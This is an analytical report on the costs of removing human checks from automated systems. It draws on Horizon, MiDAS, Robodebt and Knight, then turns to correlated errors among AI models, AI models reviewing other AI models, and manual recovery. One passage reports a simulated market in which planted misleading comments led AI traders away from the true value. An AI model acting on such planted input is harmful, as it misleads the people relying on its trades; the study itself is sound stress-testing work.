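
British post offices have used a computer system called Horizon for their accounts since about 1999. Postmasters run branches under contract, and the Post Office held them liable when money seemed to be missing. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs sometimes made Horizon show losses that never happened. Some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false data.

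In this case people did notice the errors. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived and kept complaining for years, but the Post Office insisted that the data was reliable and used it to prosecute postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales between 2000 and 2013. The inquiry thinks that only about 7.5% of defendants were acquitted, though it treats the true share as unknown. If most defendants were innocent, criminal trials, which should be a strong check on faulty accusations, caught few of the errors, probably because prosecutors assured the courts that the computer evidence was sound.

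Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses that did not exist. According to the inquiry, it is almost impossible to establish how many people were harmed. By the end of July 2026, more than 13,300 claimants had received about £1.666bn, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026), a release from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reported that the total had passed £1.7bn by late October, with 87% of claims settled.

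### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan used MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide whether people who claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud. The $52m system was meant to save money partly by removing human review, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). It ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015. Government Technology reports that the state agency has acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations from that period.

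MiDAS is the only one of the four cases with something like a comparison group, because the computer made some fraud findings alone and staff had some involvement in about 28,000 others. When the state reviewed findings the computer had made alone, 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) later reported that it had reviewed 14,454 of the findings with staff involvement, about half, and overturned 6,872, an error rate of 47.5%.

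Human involvement may have prevented far more than half of the errors, because both percentages are shares of final fraud findings, which would exclude any case that staff dismissed. Suppose the computer flags 1,000 people and is wrong about 930, the same 93%. If staff confirm all 70 real frauds and 47.5% of the confirmed findings are wrong, then about 63 false accusations got past them. Staff would have stopped the other 867, or 93% of the false accusations.

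That would be about twice the best catch rate in the experiments on AI errors, so it is hard to believe. More likely, the two groups of cases differed from the start. Nobody assigned cases to staff at random, and staff may have handled cases with better evidence. That difference could have produced the two percentages even if human review had little or no effect. "Some level of staff involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a single click. The agency was also checking its own work, and the second half of the staff-assisted cases might have had a different error rate from the first.

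In 72% of the overturned staff-assisted cases, or nearly 5,000, the agency had originally averaged a person's quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged yearly ones. These errors occurred despite human involvement, because staff who apply a faulty rule correctly will approve faulty results. In both Michigan and Australia, a reviewer with authority only over single cases might therefore have prevented little of the harm, while someone with the authority to question the rule could have prevented most of it.

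Step 2 can't be completed for the Michigan case because there is no full account of the cost. Even estimates of the number of victims vary. Applying the 47.5% rate to all 28,000 staff-assisted findings and adding the 20,000 automated ones gives about 33,000 false accusations, while Bridge Michigan says the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims. Many of them had to repay benefits they were entitled to. The state agreed to reforms in 2017 and paid out money in 2022, seven years after it stopped the automated decisions.

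### Who bore the loss

Knight's shareholders took the loss the same day. In the three public systems, the people wrongly accused paid first, often when they could not afford to, and taxpayers paid some of it back years later. Robodebt ended in 2019, but Services Australia expects to make the fixed payments under the new settlement between October 2026 and March 2027, and to begin the individually assessed ones in mid-2028. The wait has been even longer for Horizon's victims, and Fujitsu's share of that bill is still undecided. Computer Weekly reports that the chair of a parliamentary committee wanted the government to propose an equal split as its opening position in negotiations. In June 2026 the committee was still urging the company to make an interim payment, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

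For public bodies, step 4 also depends on what counts as part of the organisation. If the organisation is just the agency, taxpayers are outsiders, so compensation moves the loss from one group of outsiders to another and nearly all of it stays external. If the organisation is the whole state, including the taxpayers who fund it, full compensation makes the loss internal. Either choice is defensible, but if the choice isn't stated, the estimate could be off by the full amount of the compensation.

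The incentives look poor on either definition, because the officials who removed the checks did not pay for the consequences. Robodebt began as a budget measure and MiDAS as a way to save money, so the promised savings came early and the compensation came out of later budgets.

Incentives don't fully explain Knight's failure, however. The firm stood to lose nearly everything and still did not have a second person check eight servers, a job that might have taken an hour. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5m in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data for live quotes. It changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems had similar gaps, and its later reviews never considered that the order router might malfunction. Unlike the firm in the earlier reviewer example, Knight never weighed its savings against its expected loss. Making firms pay for outside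 harm will do less than that example suggests if firms overlook risks that already threaten their own survival.

### Choosing an attributable share

The attributable share is the chance that a check catches the error multiplied by the fraction of the cost still avoidable at that point. At Knight, a second technician checking before the market opened could have prevented the whole $460m loss. If that person had a 60% chance of spotting the missed server, the attributable share would be 60%. If someone had been certain to disconnect the router after 15 minutes of trading, the share would be about two-thirds, assuming the loss built up evenly over the 45 minutes.

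Reviewers have many chances to catch an error that repeats. If 20 reviewers work independently and each has only a 20% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one of them notices it is about 99%. The attributable share then depends mostly on whether one person's discovery stops the error everywhere else, which it did not for Horizon and Robodebt.

The share of Horizon's harm that a check would have prevented could plausibly be high or low, depending on the check. If the Post Office had given an independent team the power to investigate the first complaints and suspend all recovery of shortfalls, 80% seems reasonable, because most of the harm came after those complaints. If it had instead hired reviewers to look at each shortfall separately, with little evidence beyond Horizon's own data, they might have cleared some postmasters while prosecutions continued elsewhere. In that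 case, 20% would be a generous estimate.

The table treats the £1,666m of redress as the outside harm and spreads it over the 14 calendar years from 2000 to 2013. The numbers of comparable systems are invented.

| Attributable share | Outside cost of the missing check | Per year | Per system per year, if Horizon was 1 of 10 | Per system per year, if Horizon was 1 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £333m | £24m | £2.4m | £0.24m |
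| 80% | £1,333m | £95m | £9.5m | £0.95m |

Raising the share of the harm attributed to the missing check from 20% to 80% multiplies the estimate by four. Assuming 10 comparable systems instead of 100 multiplies it by ten, so estimates from a single, well-documented disaster can vary fortyfold. The number of comparable systems matters more here but has had far less attention. People argue about the attributable share because it sounds like a question of blame, while an inquiry has no reason to count the systems that worked.

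The years at risk can be just as uncertain. Knight moved the counter in its old function in 2005, so the dormant fault was on its servers for seven years. It became dangerous only with the faulty installation that began on 27 July 2012, less than a week before the loss. Spreading the $460m loss over seven years gives $66m a year, while spreading it over one week gives an implausible annual rate of about $24bn.

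When a disaster has several causes, the same loss can also be counted more than once. The SEC identifies at least three precautions that could have prevented Knight's loss: a double-check of the installation, a procedure for monitoring the warning e-mails, and a retest of the old function in 2005. If each would certainly have prevented the loss, each has an attributable share of 100%. Valuing the three separately and adding the results would then give a preventable loss of $1.38bn, three times the $460m Knight actually lost.

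If each precaution gets a third of the credit, the shares add up to the correct total, but they don't measure what a firm would lose by dropping one precaution. That loss depends on which other checks remain, as with the human and AI reviewers earlier. In this scenario, the double-check is worth the full $460m at a firm with no other precautions, and much less at a firm that already acts on its warning e-mails.

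### Compensation as a measure of harm

For the public systems, compensation is the only large, reliable number available, but it does not measure the harm itself. Robodebt compensation rose more than fivefold, from A$112m to A$587m, years after the scheme had ended. The harm had not grown fivefold in that time; the victims' lawyers had appealed against the first settlement and negotiated a better one.

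Horizon's total is also still rising. According to government figures, £1,176m had been paid by August 2025 and £1,666m by July 2026, so an estimate made at the earlier date would have been about 30% lower.

Compensation payments can be larger than the loss. In Horizon's largest scheme, more than 9,300 people had received about £704m in fixed sums, or roughly £75,000 each. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, some claimants had been liable for only tens or hundreds of pounds. Distress and lost reputation may justify paying much more than those amounts, but a fixed sum doesn't measure anybody's distress. The inquiry also recommended awards at the top end of the range a civil court would give. That recommendation is a decision about fairness, and it would raise the total even if the harm stayed the same.

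Compensation totals also leave out some harm. Robodebt victims had to register to receive anything from the new settlement (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). About 125,000 did, equal to roughly a third of the 381,000 people who had repaid money they did not owe. Horizon also harmed postmasters' families, and the inquiry recommended a new process to compensate close relatives. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, adds that legal costs and repayments to litigation funders took a significant part of some settlements, so victims kept less than the headline figures suggest.

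The inquiry linked at least 13 suicides to the scandal, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*. At the €3.27m per death that Schroten and colleagues used for transport accidents, these deaths would add about €43m, which is small compared with £1,666m. Most of the measured harm would still be to the thousands of people who lost money, work, health or reputation. Transport economists have standard prices for injuries and deaths, but there are none for wrongful accusations.

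The total should also include legal costs. Legal fees for running the Horizon redress schemes had reached £126.1m by the end of June 2026, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). That is about 8p for each pound of redress, far less than the dollar or more per dollar of compensation that Polinsky and Shavell found for product liability. But it excludes the cost of claimants' own lawyers and of the years of litigation before the schemes existed. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office spent £308m on law firms over 11 years. The two sums may overlap, so adding them could count some fees twice.

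### Hindsight and famous cases

Once investigators know how a disaster happened, they also know where a check should have been. The SEC claims only that a double-check "could have" identified the missed server. Before 1 August, a second technician would have been checking one ordinary installation among many, with no reason to suspect the eighth server. The 97 e-mails look like an obvious warning now, but they may not have at the time if similar messages often arrived on mornings when nothing was wrong. The SEC's order doesn't include a count of those messages.

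A fairer way to estimate this would be to mix records from before the failure with records from uneventful days, and give them all to people who don't know the outcome. The share who find the fault would give a realistic catch rate, and their false alarms would show part of the cost of the check. None of the four official investigations did this.

The objection that faults are obvious only in hindsight is weaker for the Horizon and Robodebt cases, because postmasters and tribunals identified the faults while the harm was still going on. It is uncertain whether the organisations would have listened to more reviewers. Given how they responded to the warnings they had, adding reviewers alone would probably not have changed much.

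Famous failures also make a poor sample. Suppose 1,000 agencies each drop a check. Nothing goes wrong at 900 of them, 99 cause £1m of harm each, and one causes £1bn. The average is about £1.1m per agency. An analyst who knows only the £1bn case and can think of nine similar agencies will divide the harm by ten and report an average of £100m, roughly 90 times too much. Knight, Robodebt, Horizon and MiDAS all resemble that one agency, because systems that work don't lead to official inquiries.

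But a failure must also be discovered to become famous, and some stay hidden for decades. Lloyd reported in October 2026 that the British government had announced an investigation into software that post offices used before Horizon, so before about 2000. There may be other systems whose victims still believe the computer was right. A short record can also miss the largest losses, and none of these four cases involves a service that stopped working, as many did in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. Studying famous cases therefore probably overstates the losses from a typical system, but it is much less clear whether it overstates the average, which includes disasters that nobody has found or that have not happened yet.

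### From older software to AI

Robodebt's error was a single division that averaged people's income, so the government could find the people affected by searching for debts based on averaging. An AI system that reads each claim separately may make a different mistake each time, which would limit the number of people harmed by any one fault but make victims harder to identify and compensate. A capable model might also have detected that averaging makes no sense for a student with a summer job. The failure rate of a 2015 benefits calculation is therefore close to useless for forecasting the failure rate of an AI system today.

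The organisations' behaviour seems more likely to recur with AI. The Post Office trusted its computer over thousands of people with first-hand knowledge, and it had years to reconsider. An organisation using AI would face similar pressures to defend its system, and if it had dismissed the staff who understood the work, fewer people inside could contradict it. However, Horizon and Robodebt are now standard warnings, and a court today may be slower to accept that a computer must be right.

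A sensible estimate would take only some of its inputs from history. Past cases give a rough idea of how long a faulty system can keep running after people complain, how large the harm can get and who bears it. Tests of the AI system and its actual reviewers are a much better source for the failure rate and the catch rate. The number of comparable systems would have to come from a register of deployments that includes those where nothing has gone wrong.

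## Errors that many organisations make together

The historical method divides the cost of one failure among similar systems, as if each system failed independently. That may be a poor assumption for AI, because many organisations buy their models from the same few companies. Errors are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if systems failed independently. Suppose two firms each make a serious error on one day in 100. If the errors are independent, both firms will make one on the same day about once in 10,000 days. A rate of once in 500 days would mean the errors are correlated.

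*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the failure of a single model that many organisations have adopted from the correlated failure of several different models. In the first case, the organisations share a supplier and all fail when it sends out a faulty update, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. In the second, they have different suppliers whose systems make the same mistake, perhaps because they were trained on similar data. Switching to a smaller supplier protects a firm from an outage at the big one but does little against a mistake that every supplier's system makes. Shared mistakes are also harder to notice than outages. If 50 banks use different systems that all misjudge the same kind of borrower, nobody may find out for years.

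### One hundred firms

Correlation does not change the average number of failures. If 100 firms each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, an average of one fails per year, whether the failures are scattered or all happen at once. Correlation raises the expected loss only if harm grows faster than the number of firms failing. It may well do so, because customers can switch to a competitor when one firm fails, but not when all 100 do.

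Suppose each firm that fails loses 1 unit of money, and outsiders lose 0.1 × K², where K is the number of firms that fail that year. Outsiders then lose 0.1 units if one firm fails, 10 units if ten fail and 1,000 units if 100 fail. The average of K² is the variance of K plus the square of its mean. If failures are independent, the variance is 0.99 and the mean is 1, so outsiders lose about 0.2 units a year on average.

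Now suppose that 30% of each firm's failure probability comes from one event that hits all 100 firms. The event has a 0.3% chance of happening each year and costs outsiders 1,000 units, which adds 3 units to the expected loss. Separate failures add about 0.1, bringing the total to 3.1 units a year. This is more than 15 times the expected loss if all failures were independent, although the average number of failures is still one a year.

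Nuclear engineers have used this kind of calculation for decades. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes a "beta factor" model that splits the failure probability Q of a component, such as a pump, into an independent part and a common part:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

In the example, β is 0.3. In the model, a common cause disables every component in the group, so the NRC and most plant operators prefer more detailed models that allow for partial failures. If the event happened twice as often but hit only a random 50 of the 100 firms each time, each firm would be just as likely to fail, yet the outside loss would be about 1.6 units instead of 3.1.

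Suppose one firm adds an independent check that makes it immune to the common event. The event then hits 99 firms and costs outsiders about 980 units, so outsiders' expected loss falls by about 0.06 units a year. This is six times the firm's own expected loss of 0.01 from all causes, and 20 times the 0.003 that the check saves the firm. A check costing 0.02 units a year would therefore benefit society overall, but the firm would lose money on it. If all failures were independent, a check that prevented the same share of the firm's failures would save outsiders only about 0.0009 units.

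The marginal external cost is the same 0.06 when a firm removes such a check and all the other firms are already exposed. If only half of the firms were exposed, it would be 0.03.

These results depend heavily on how fast harm grows. In the table, one failure always costs outsiders 0.1 units.

| Outside loss when K firms fail | Independent failures | 30% from a common event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × K | 0.10 | 0.10 |
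| 0.1 × K^1.5 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 × K² | 0.20 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 × K³ | 0.49 | 300 |

If harm is proportional to the number of failures, correlation between failures does not raise the expected loss. It could reduce the expected loss if harm levels off as failures increase. For example, if 100 firms leak the same person's address, the last leak does that person little further harm.

Using several suppliers reduces the outside loss if their faults are independent. With ten suppliers that each serve ten firms and each have a separate 0.3% chance of a fault, the loss falls from 3.1 units to less than 0.5. How much AI customers would benefit depends on whether models from different companies make different mistakes.

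### Different companies, same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement. It used the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On the one with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

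Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one standard deviation increase in both models' accuracy raised it by about 13 points. On the larger leaderboard, accuracy mattered less than a shared company or a shared base architecture. Firms that each choose the best model available may therefore make similar errors even if they use different suppliers.

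This measure leaves out how often two models are wrong at the same time, which matters more for joint failures. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, comes closer to measuring this by correlating the size and direction of forecasting errors. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, which Spiro compares with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some models had probably seen some of the outcomes in training, but removing the questions suspected of this barely changed the average correlation.

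Spiro's correlations probably overstate shared mistakes. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all forecasters face the same outcome. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither had made an avoidable mistake. The human range also comes from other research, so the gap between people and models might shrink if both answered the same questions. The models tested, which include GPT-4o, are also old by now.

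A firm that wants a second model with different weaknesses needs a way to choose one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether ordinary writing samples could help. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the text, as a zip program does. If two models' responses compressed together take up little more space than one model's responses compressed alone, the two models share many patterns. The researchers adjusted this measure for how often each character appears, then compared it with shared failures on ten unrelated benchmarks.

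Pairs of models with more distinct writing patterns shared fewer failures. The rank correlation across the 703 pairs was −0.216 after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Shared failure beyond chance fell by about half from the least to the most distinct band of pairs, from 0.167 to 0.086 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Similarity of meaning, the more obvious thing to compare, made almost no difference between the bands. The correlation is weak, though, and even the most distinct pairs failed together more often than chance.

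Some apparent shared errors are faults in the tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question that all four tested models answered with D when the official answer was B, which could mean the official answer was wrong. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, compared 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one very small model.

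Faulty answer keys could also make better models' errors look more correlated than they are. Suppose that 2% of a test's official answers are wrong and the models' real errors are independent. Two models that each get 20% of the other questions wrong will have an apparent error correlation of about 0.07. For two models that each get only 2% wrong, the apparent correlation will be about 0.5, because the faulty questions now account for about half of the answers marked wrong. The finding that correlation rises with capability therefore needs support from tasks without an answer key.

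### A simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, provide some. They studied AI models as traders in a simulated market, where an asset has a true value known to the experimenters. They split each trade into a corrective part, which responds to the gap between the price and the true value, and a non-corrective part, which is everything else. If N traders' non-corrective parts each have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

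(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as traders join the market, because independent deviations cancel out. The other term, ρσ², stays the same however many traders there are, so the sum cannot fall below it.

To measure ρ, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps, trends, volatility and analysts' views. The variance for a single model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so ρ was close to 0.5. At those values, going from ten traders to a thousand would reduce the variance only from about 0.011 to 0.010. More capable models were more correlated with each other, on both capability measures they tried. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

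This evidence is limited because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, and one unusual model is in six of the pairs. The non-corrective part can also include good judgement, as Ross and colleagues accept. A sensible trader responds to trends and analysts' views as well as to the price gap, so capable models may agree partly because they are all reacting correctly.

The next experiment was a 100-round market with AI traders, a market maker who quoted prices, and "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. The true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As AI traders replaced noise traders, the average gap between price and true value, known as the tracking error, fell steadily. With only AI traders, it was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded the most cautiously, so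 prices took longer to correct. AI traders also made the market's worst moments more unstable.

In the last experiment, every AI trader received eight comments each round saying that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high and that it should trade on a lower estimate. The tracking error now rose with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times the level in a market of noise traders alone. Every AI trade had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but only 68% of Gemini's trades, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when the comments were misleading.

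The comparison with noise traders favours the noise traders, who cannot be misled because they read nothing. Human traders who read eight unanimous comments every day might make the same mistake as the AI traders. Each market also contained copies of a single AI model, so the experiment did not test whether the same false report would mislead different companies' models. The experiment is good evidence that one false report can turn many accurate traders into a source of error, but weaker evidence that AI traders are more dangerous than human ones.

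### AI reviewing AI

A firm that dismisses its human reviewers may ask another AI model to check the work. The value of this check depends on the correlation between the two models' errors. With n reviewers and an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent reviewers that would provide the same amount of information:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built ten AI judges from five small models with two prompts each, and had them decide which of two answers was better. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They also tested three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). These were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together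 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

Suppose one such model does the work, another checks it, and each is wrong 8% of the time. The checker would catch 92% of the errors if its mistakes were independent of the first model's, but only about 40% if the correlation were 0.56. The lower figure is close to the best human rates in the experiments described earlier. The calculation assumes that checking is as hard as doing the work, which is not always true.

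Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the 0.56. To explain all of it, they would have to affect about 5% of the test, which would mean that more than half of these models' apparent errors were not errors. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the key hardly changed their estimate for the small models, but those models were right only 63% of the time, so a few of them would have had little effect anyway.

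*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even less independence. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their combined judgments were worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time; independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. A firm that approves work whenever its AI reviewers agree would therefore miss far more errors than it expects. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

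Mixing strong and weak models gives more independence but doesn't always give better decisions. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, a mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, while the three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4. Yet the three models' majority vote was right more often (93.3% against 91.5%). On a set of safety questions, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

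AI reviewers can also distort the inputs to a cost estimate. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another, it overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A firm that uses an AI grader to measure its error rate could therefore underestimate that rate.

### How independent human reviewers are

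People's errors are correlated too, though apparently less so. Kohli estimates that ten human judges were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same tasks. But the correct answer in that test was defined as whatever most of 100 people had said, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct. The real correlation between people may therefore be higher.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written medical cases. A physician and a model were less likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than two models were. When a model missed the right diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30 to 38% of the time, depending on the model, and a group of five physicians did so 55 to 65% of the time. Physicians' errors were still positively correlated with the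 models' errors, because individual physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, more often than in the cases that a model missed.

Difficult cases probably explain much of this, since anyone can struggle with ambiguous symptoms. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* covers 40 cases of rare disease. The model missed four, and most of the physicians in both experience groups missed the same four. Four misses prove little, but a firm might most want a human check on rare and unusual cases. Knight and Leveson found the same problem in software in 1986. They ran a million tests on 27 independently developed versions of a program, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

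Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, suggest that hospitals measure how often their clinicians and an AI tool are wrong on the same cases before they adopt the tool. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 95, the model is wrong in 75, and both are wrong in 15. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about seven. Few hospitals could establish independence this way, because even clinicians and a model with independent errors would pass the proposed test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000.

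In these comparisons, people and models work separately. Once reviewers see the AI's answer, they often follow it, and their errors become more like the AI's, as in the mammogram experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which wrong AI advice lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. Models can also copy people. In another trial they cite, the model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. Having both answer before either sees the other's work is an easy way to keep some independence.

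Even a careful reviewer can give agreement too much weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's evidence as new when some of it repeats what the person already knows. If the person trusts the AI fully and more than half of its evidence is repeated, a more capable AI can make the person less accurate. Distrust offers some protection against this, but it can also lead people to underuse good information. In the paper's data on 643 people who answered questions with AI help, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, yet people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

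Reviewers sometimes do much better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people who used an AI assistant to review court cases caught most of its mistakes.

The cost to outsiders also depends on whether reviewers at different firms make their judgements independently. In the 100-firm example, suppose every firm has a reviewer with a 40% chance of stopping the common failure. If the reviewers' judgements are independent, about 60 firms still fail when the event occurs, and the expected cost to outsiders falls from 3 units a year to 1.1. If the reviewers all succeed or all fail together, the expected cost falls only to 1.8 units a year. Reviewers who follow the same checklist may be closer to succeeding or failing together, like the Michigan staff who averaged people's wages just as the computer did.

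### When shared accuracy outweighs shared error

A shared system can still be better for society if it fails much less often. Suppose 100 firms replace separate processes, which fail independently 1% of the time, with AI systems, and a common event causes 30% of the AI systems' failures. Before the change, the firms together lose 1 unit a year and outsiders lose 0.2. Society as a whole gains if the AI systems' failure rate is below about 0.3%. Outsiders are no worse off only if it is below about 0.065%, roughly one-fifteenth of the old rate.

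At failure rates between these two, the total loss to society falls but the loss to outsiders rises. At a rate of 0.2%, for example, the total falls from 1.2 units to about 0.8, while the outsiders' loss triples from 0.2 to 0.6. A government might reasonably welcome such a change and still require the firms to insure against the common event.

The market simulation gives a similar trade-off. If misleading information circulated more than about 14 to 20% of the time, the average pricing error would be larger with AI traders than with noise traders, even if AI traders removed all error the rest of the time. If harm grew with the square of the error, the threshold would be only 2 to 4%. Nobody has measured how often real traders all receive the same false information.

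*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that using one algorithm for every decision of a given type is less harmful than critics suppose. The danger of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out, doesn't automatically carry over to decisions about people. The paper also questions the common fear that a shared algorithm makes the same applicants more likely to be rejected everywhere.

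Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs. Each firm had the same job to fill and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its AI model ranked highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview at all. That share would have been about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random, and 75% if they had all used one model. Some of those excluded were presumably unsuited to the job and should have been rejected everywhere, so the simulation gives an upper limit on the harm from shared errors. It also illustrates why harm can grow faster than the number of errors, since 20 wrongful rejections can keep somebody out of work, while a single one is a nuisance.

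### From test answers to money

The 1% failure rate, the 30% common share, the 0.1 units of harm from a single failure and the squared growth in the 100-firm example are all assumptions. The research has measured how often models give wrong answers to the same questions, not how often firms fail in the same year.

Suppose two lenders use different models that both underestimate the risk of lending to self-employed people. If 10% of applicants are self-employed every year, each lender makes a steady stream of bad loans and sets its interest rates accordingly. Their errors are perfectly shared but cause no disaster. Both lenders could get into trouble together if a recession hits the self-employed, or if a new tax rule makes many more people register as self-employed. A joint failure requires a shared blind spot and an event that puts many cases into it at once. Benchmarks give some information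 about blind spots but almost none about these events.

With squared harm, the expected loss depends only on the failure rate and the average correlation between pairs of firms, so the published correlations can still be used. A correlation of 0.21, from Hossain and colleagues' small models, gives an outside loss of 2.3 units a year. Spiro's average of 0.77 gives 7.7. Changing the growth of harm from K^1.5 to K³ raises the loss from 0.39 units to 300. Better measurements of model correlation would therefore remove only a small part of the uncertainty. It matters much more whether customers could switch to a working competitor and how long the failed firms would take to recover, and AI benchmarks don't cover either.

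Finance has come closest to testing the whole chain. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) sets out a market model in which correlated AI signals, the effect of trades on prices and feedback from predictions amplify one another. According to *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026), Meng and Chen tested a model of this kind on the holdings that large investors report to the SEC, and the data supported its prediction that risk rises faster than AI adoption. The second paper's own model covers how US interest-rate policy affects other countries, and in it the effect of AI can change direction with market conditions. The two papers don't contradict each other, because one measures extreme risk and the other an average effect. Neither estimates the monetary cost of harm to people outside the market.

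Insurers have their own reason to want such a price, because a failure shared by many customers could produce many claims at once. Insurers may also make shared errors themselves. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, warns that insurers who reuse the same AI models come to depend on the same predictions and providers.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates common-cause failures, in which several components fail for the same reason, from records of past incidents. Its preferred method counts how many components failed in each incident and calculates the share of incidents that involved one component, two components and so on. The NRC says elsewhere that common-cause failure often accounts for a substantial part of the risk when a plant falls short of its required standards. An equivalent record for AI would list how many organisations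 each incident affected, including the many incidents that affected only one.

Such a record, even a rough count of incidents at several firms, would settle some questions quickly, because if 2% of each firm's failure probability came from an event that hit everyone, the outside loss in the example would be about twice the independent figure. But the NRC's handbook warns that data are scarce for large groups of components, and those groups are pumps and generators at a single site. In the 100-firm example, the common event happens about once in 333 years. A regulator with ten years of complete records would have a 97% chance of never having seen it, and would probably conclude that outsiders lose about 0.12 units a year.

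## The value of being able to recover by hand

The cost of a shared failure depends partly on how long it lasts and how much of the service people can keep going in the meantime. Recovery capacity is the people, skills and procedures that keep a service running, or restore it, when automation fails. Unlike a check, which stops an error before it does harm, recovery capacity makes a failure smaller or shorter without changing how likely it is.

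A firm can get better at recovering from failures without getting better at preventing them. Rose (2025) quotes a Southwest Airlines executive who would rather have many outages with a five-minute recovery than one that stops the airline for a day. Twelve five-minute outages add up to one hour, but counting only the number of outages would make an airline that had them look less reliable than one that stopped for a day.

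### The cost of an outage

The loss from an outage is the service lost over time multiplied by its value:

loss = share of the service lost × value of a full day's service, added up over every day of the outage

Suppose an automated service fails once every ten years, for five days, at a cost of $20m a day. With no fallback, each outage costs $100m. If staff can run 60% of the service by hand, they save $12m a day, or $60m per outage. Averaged over ten years, their ability to do this is worth $6m a year.

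| Recovery capacity | Loss per outage | Saving per outage | Saving a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100m | 0 | 0 |
| Staff run 60% at once | $40m | $60m | $6m |
| Staff run 60% after a day's delay | $52m | $48m | $4.8m |
| Repairs take half as long | $50m | $50m | $5m |
| Staff run 60% at once and repairs take half as long | $20m | $80m | $8m |

The last row saves $80m, not $110m, because faster repair leaves less time for hand operation to be useful.

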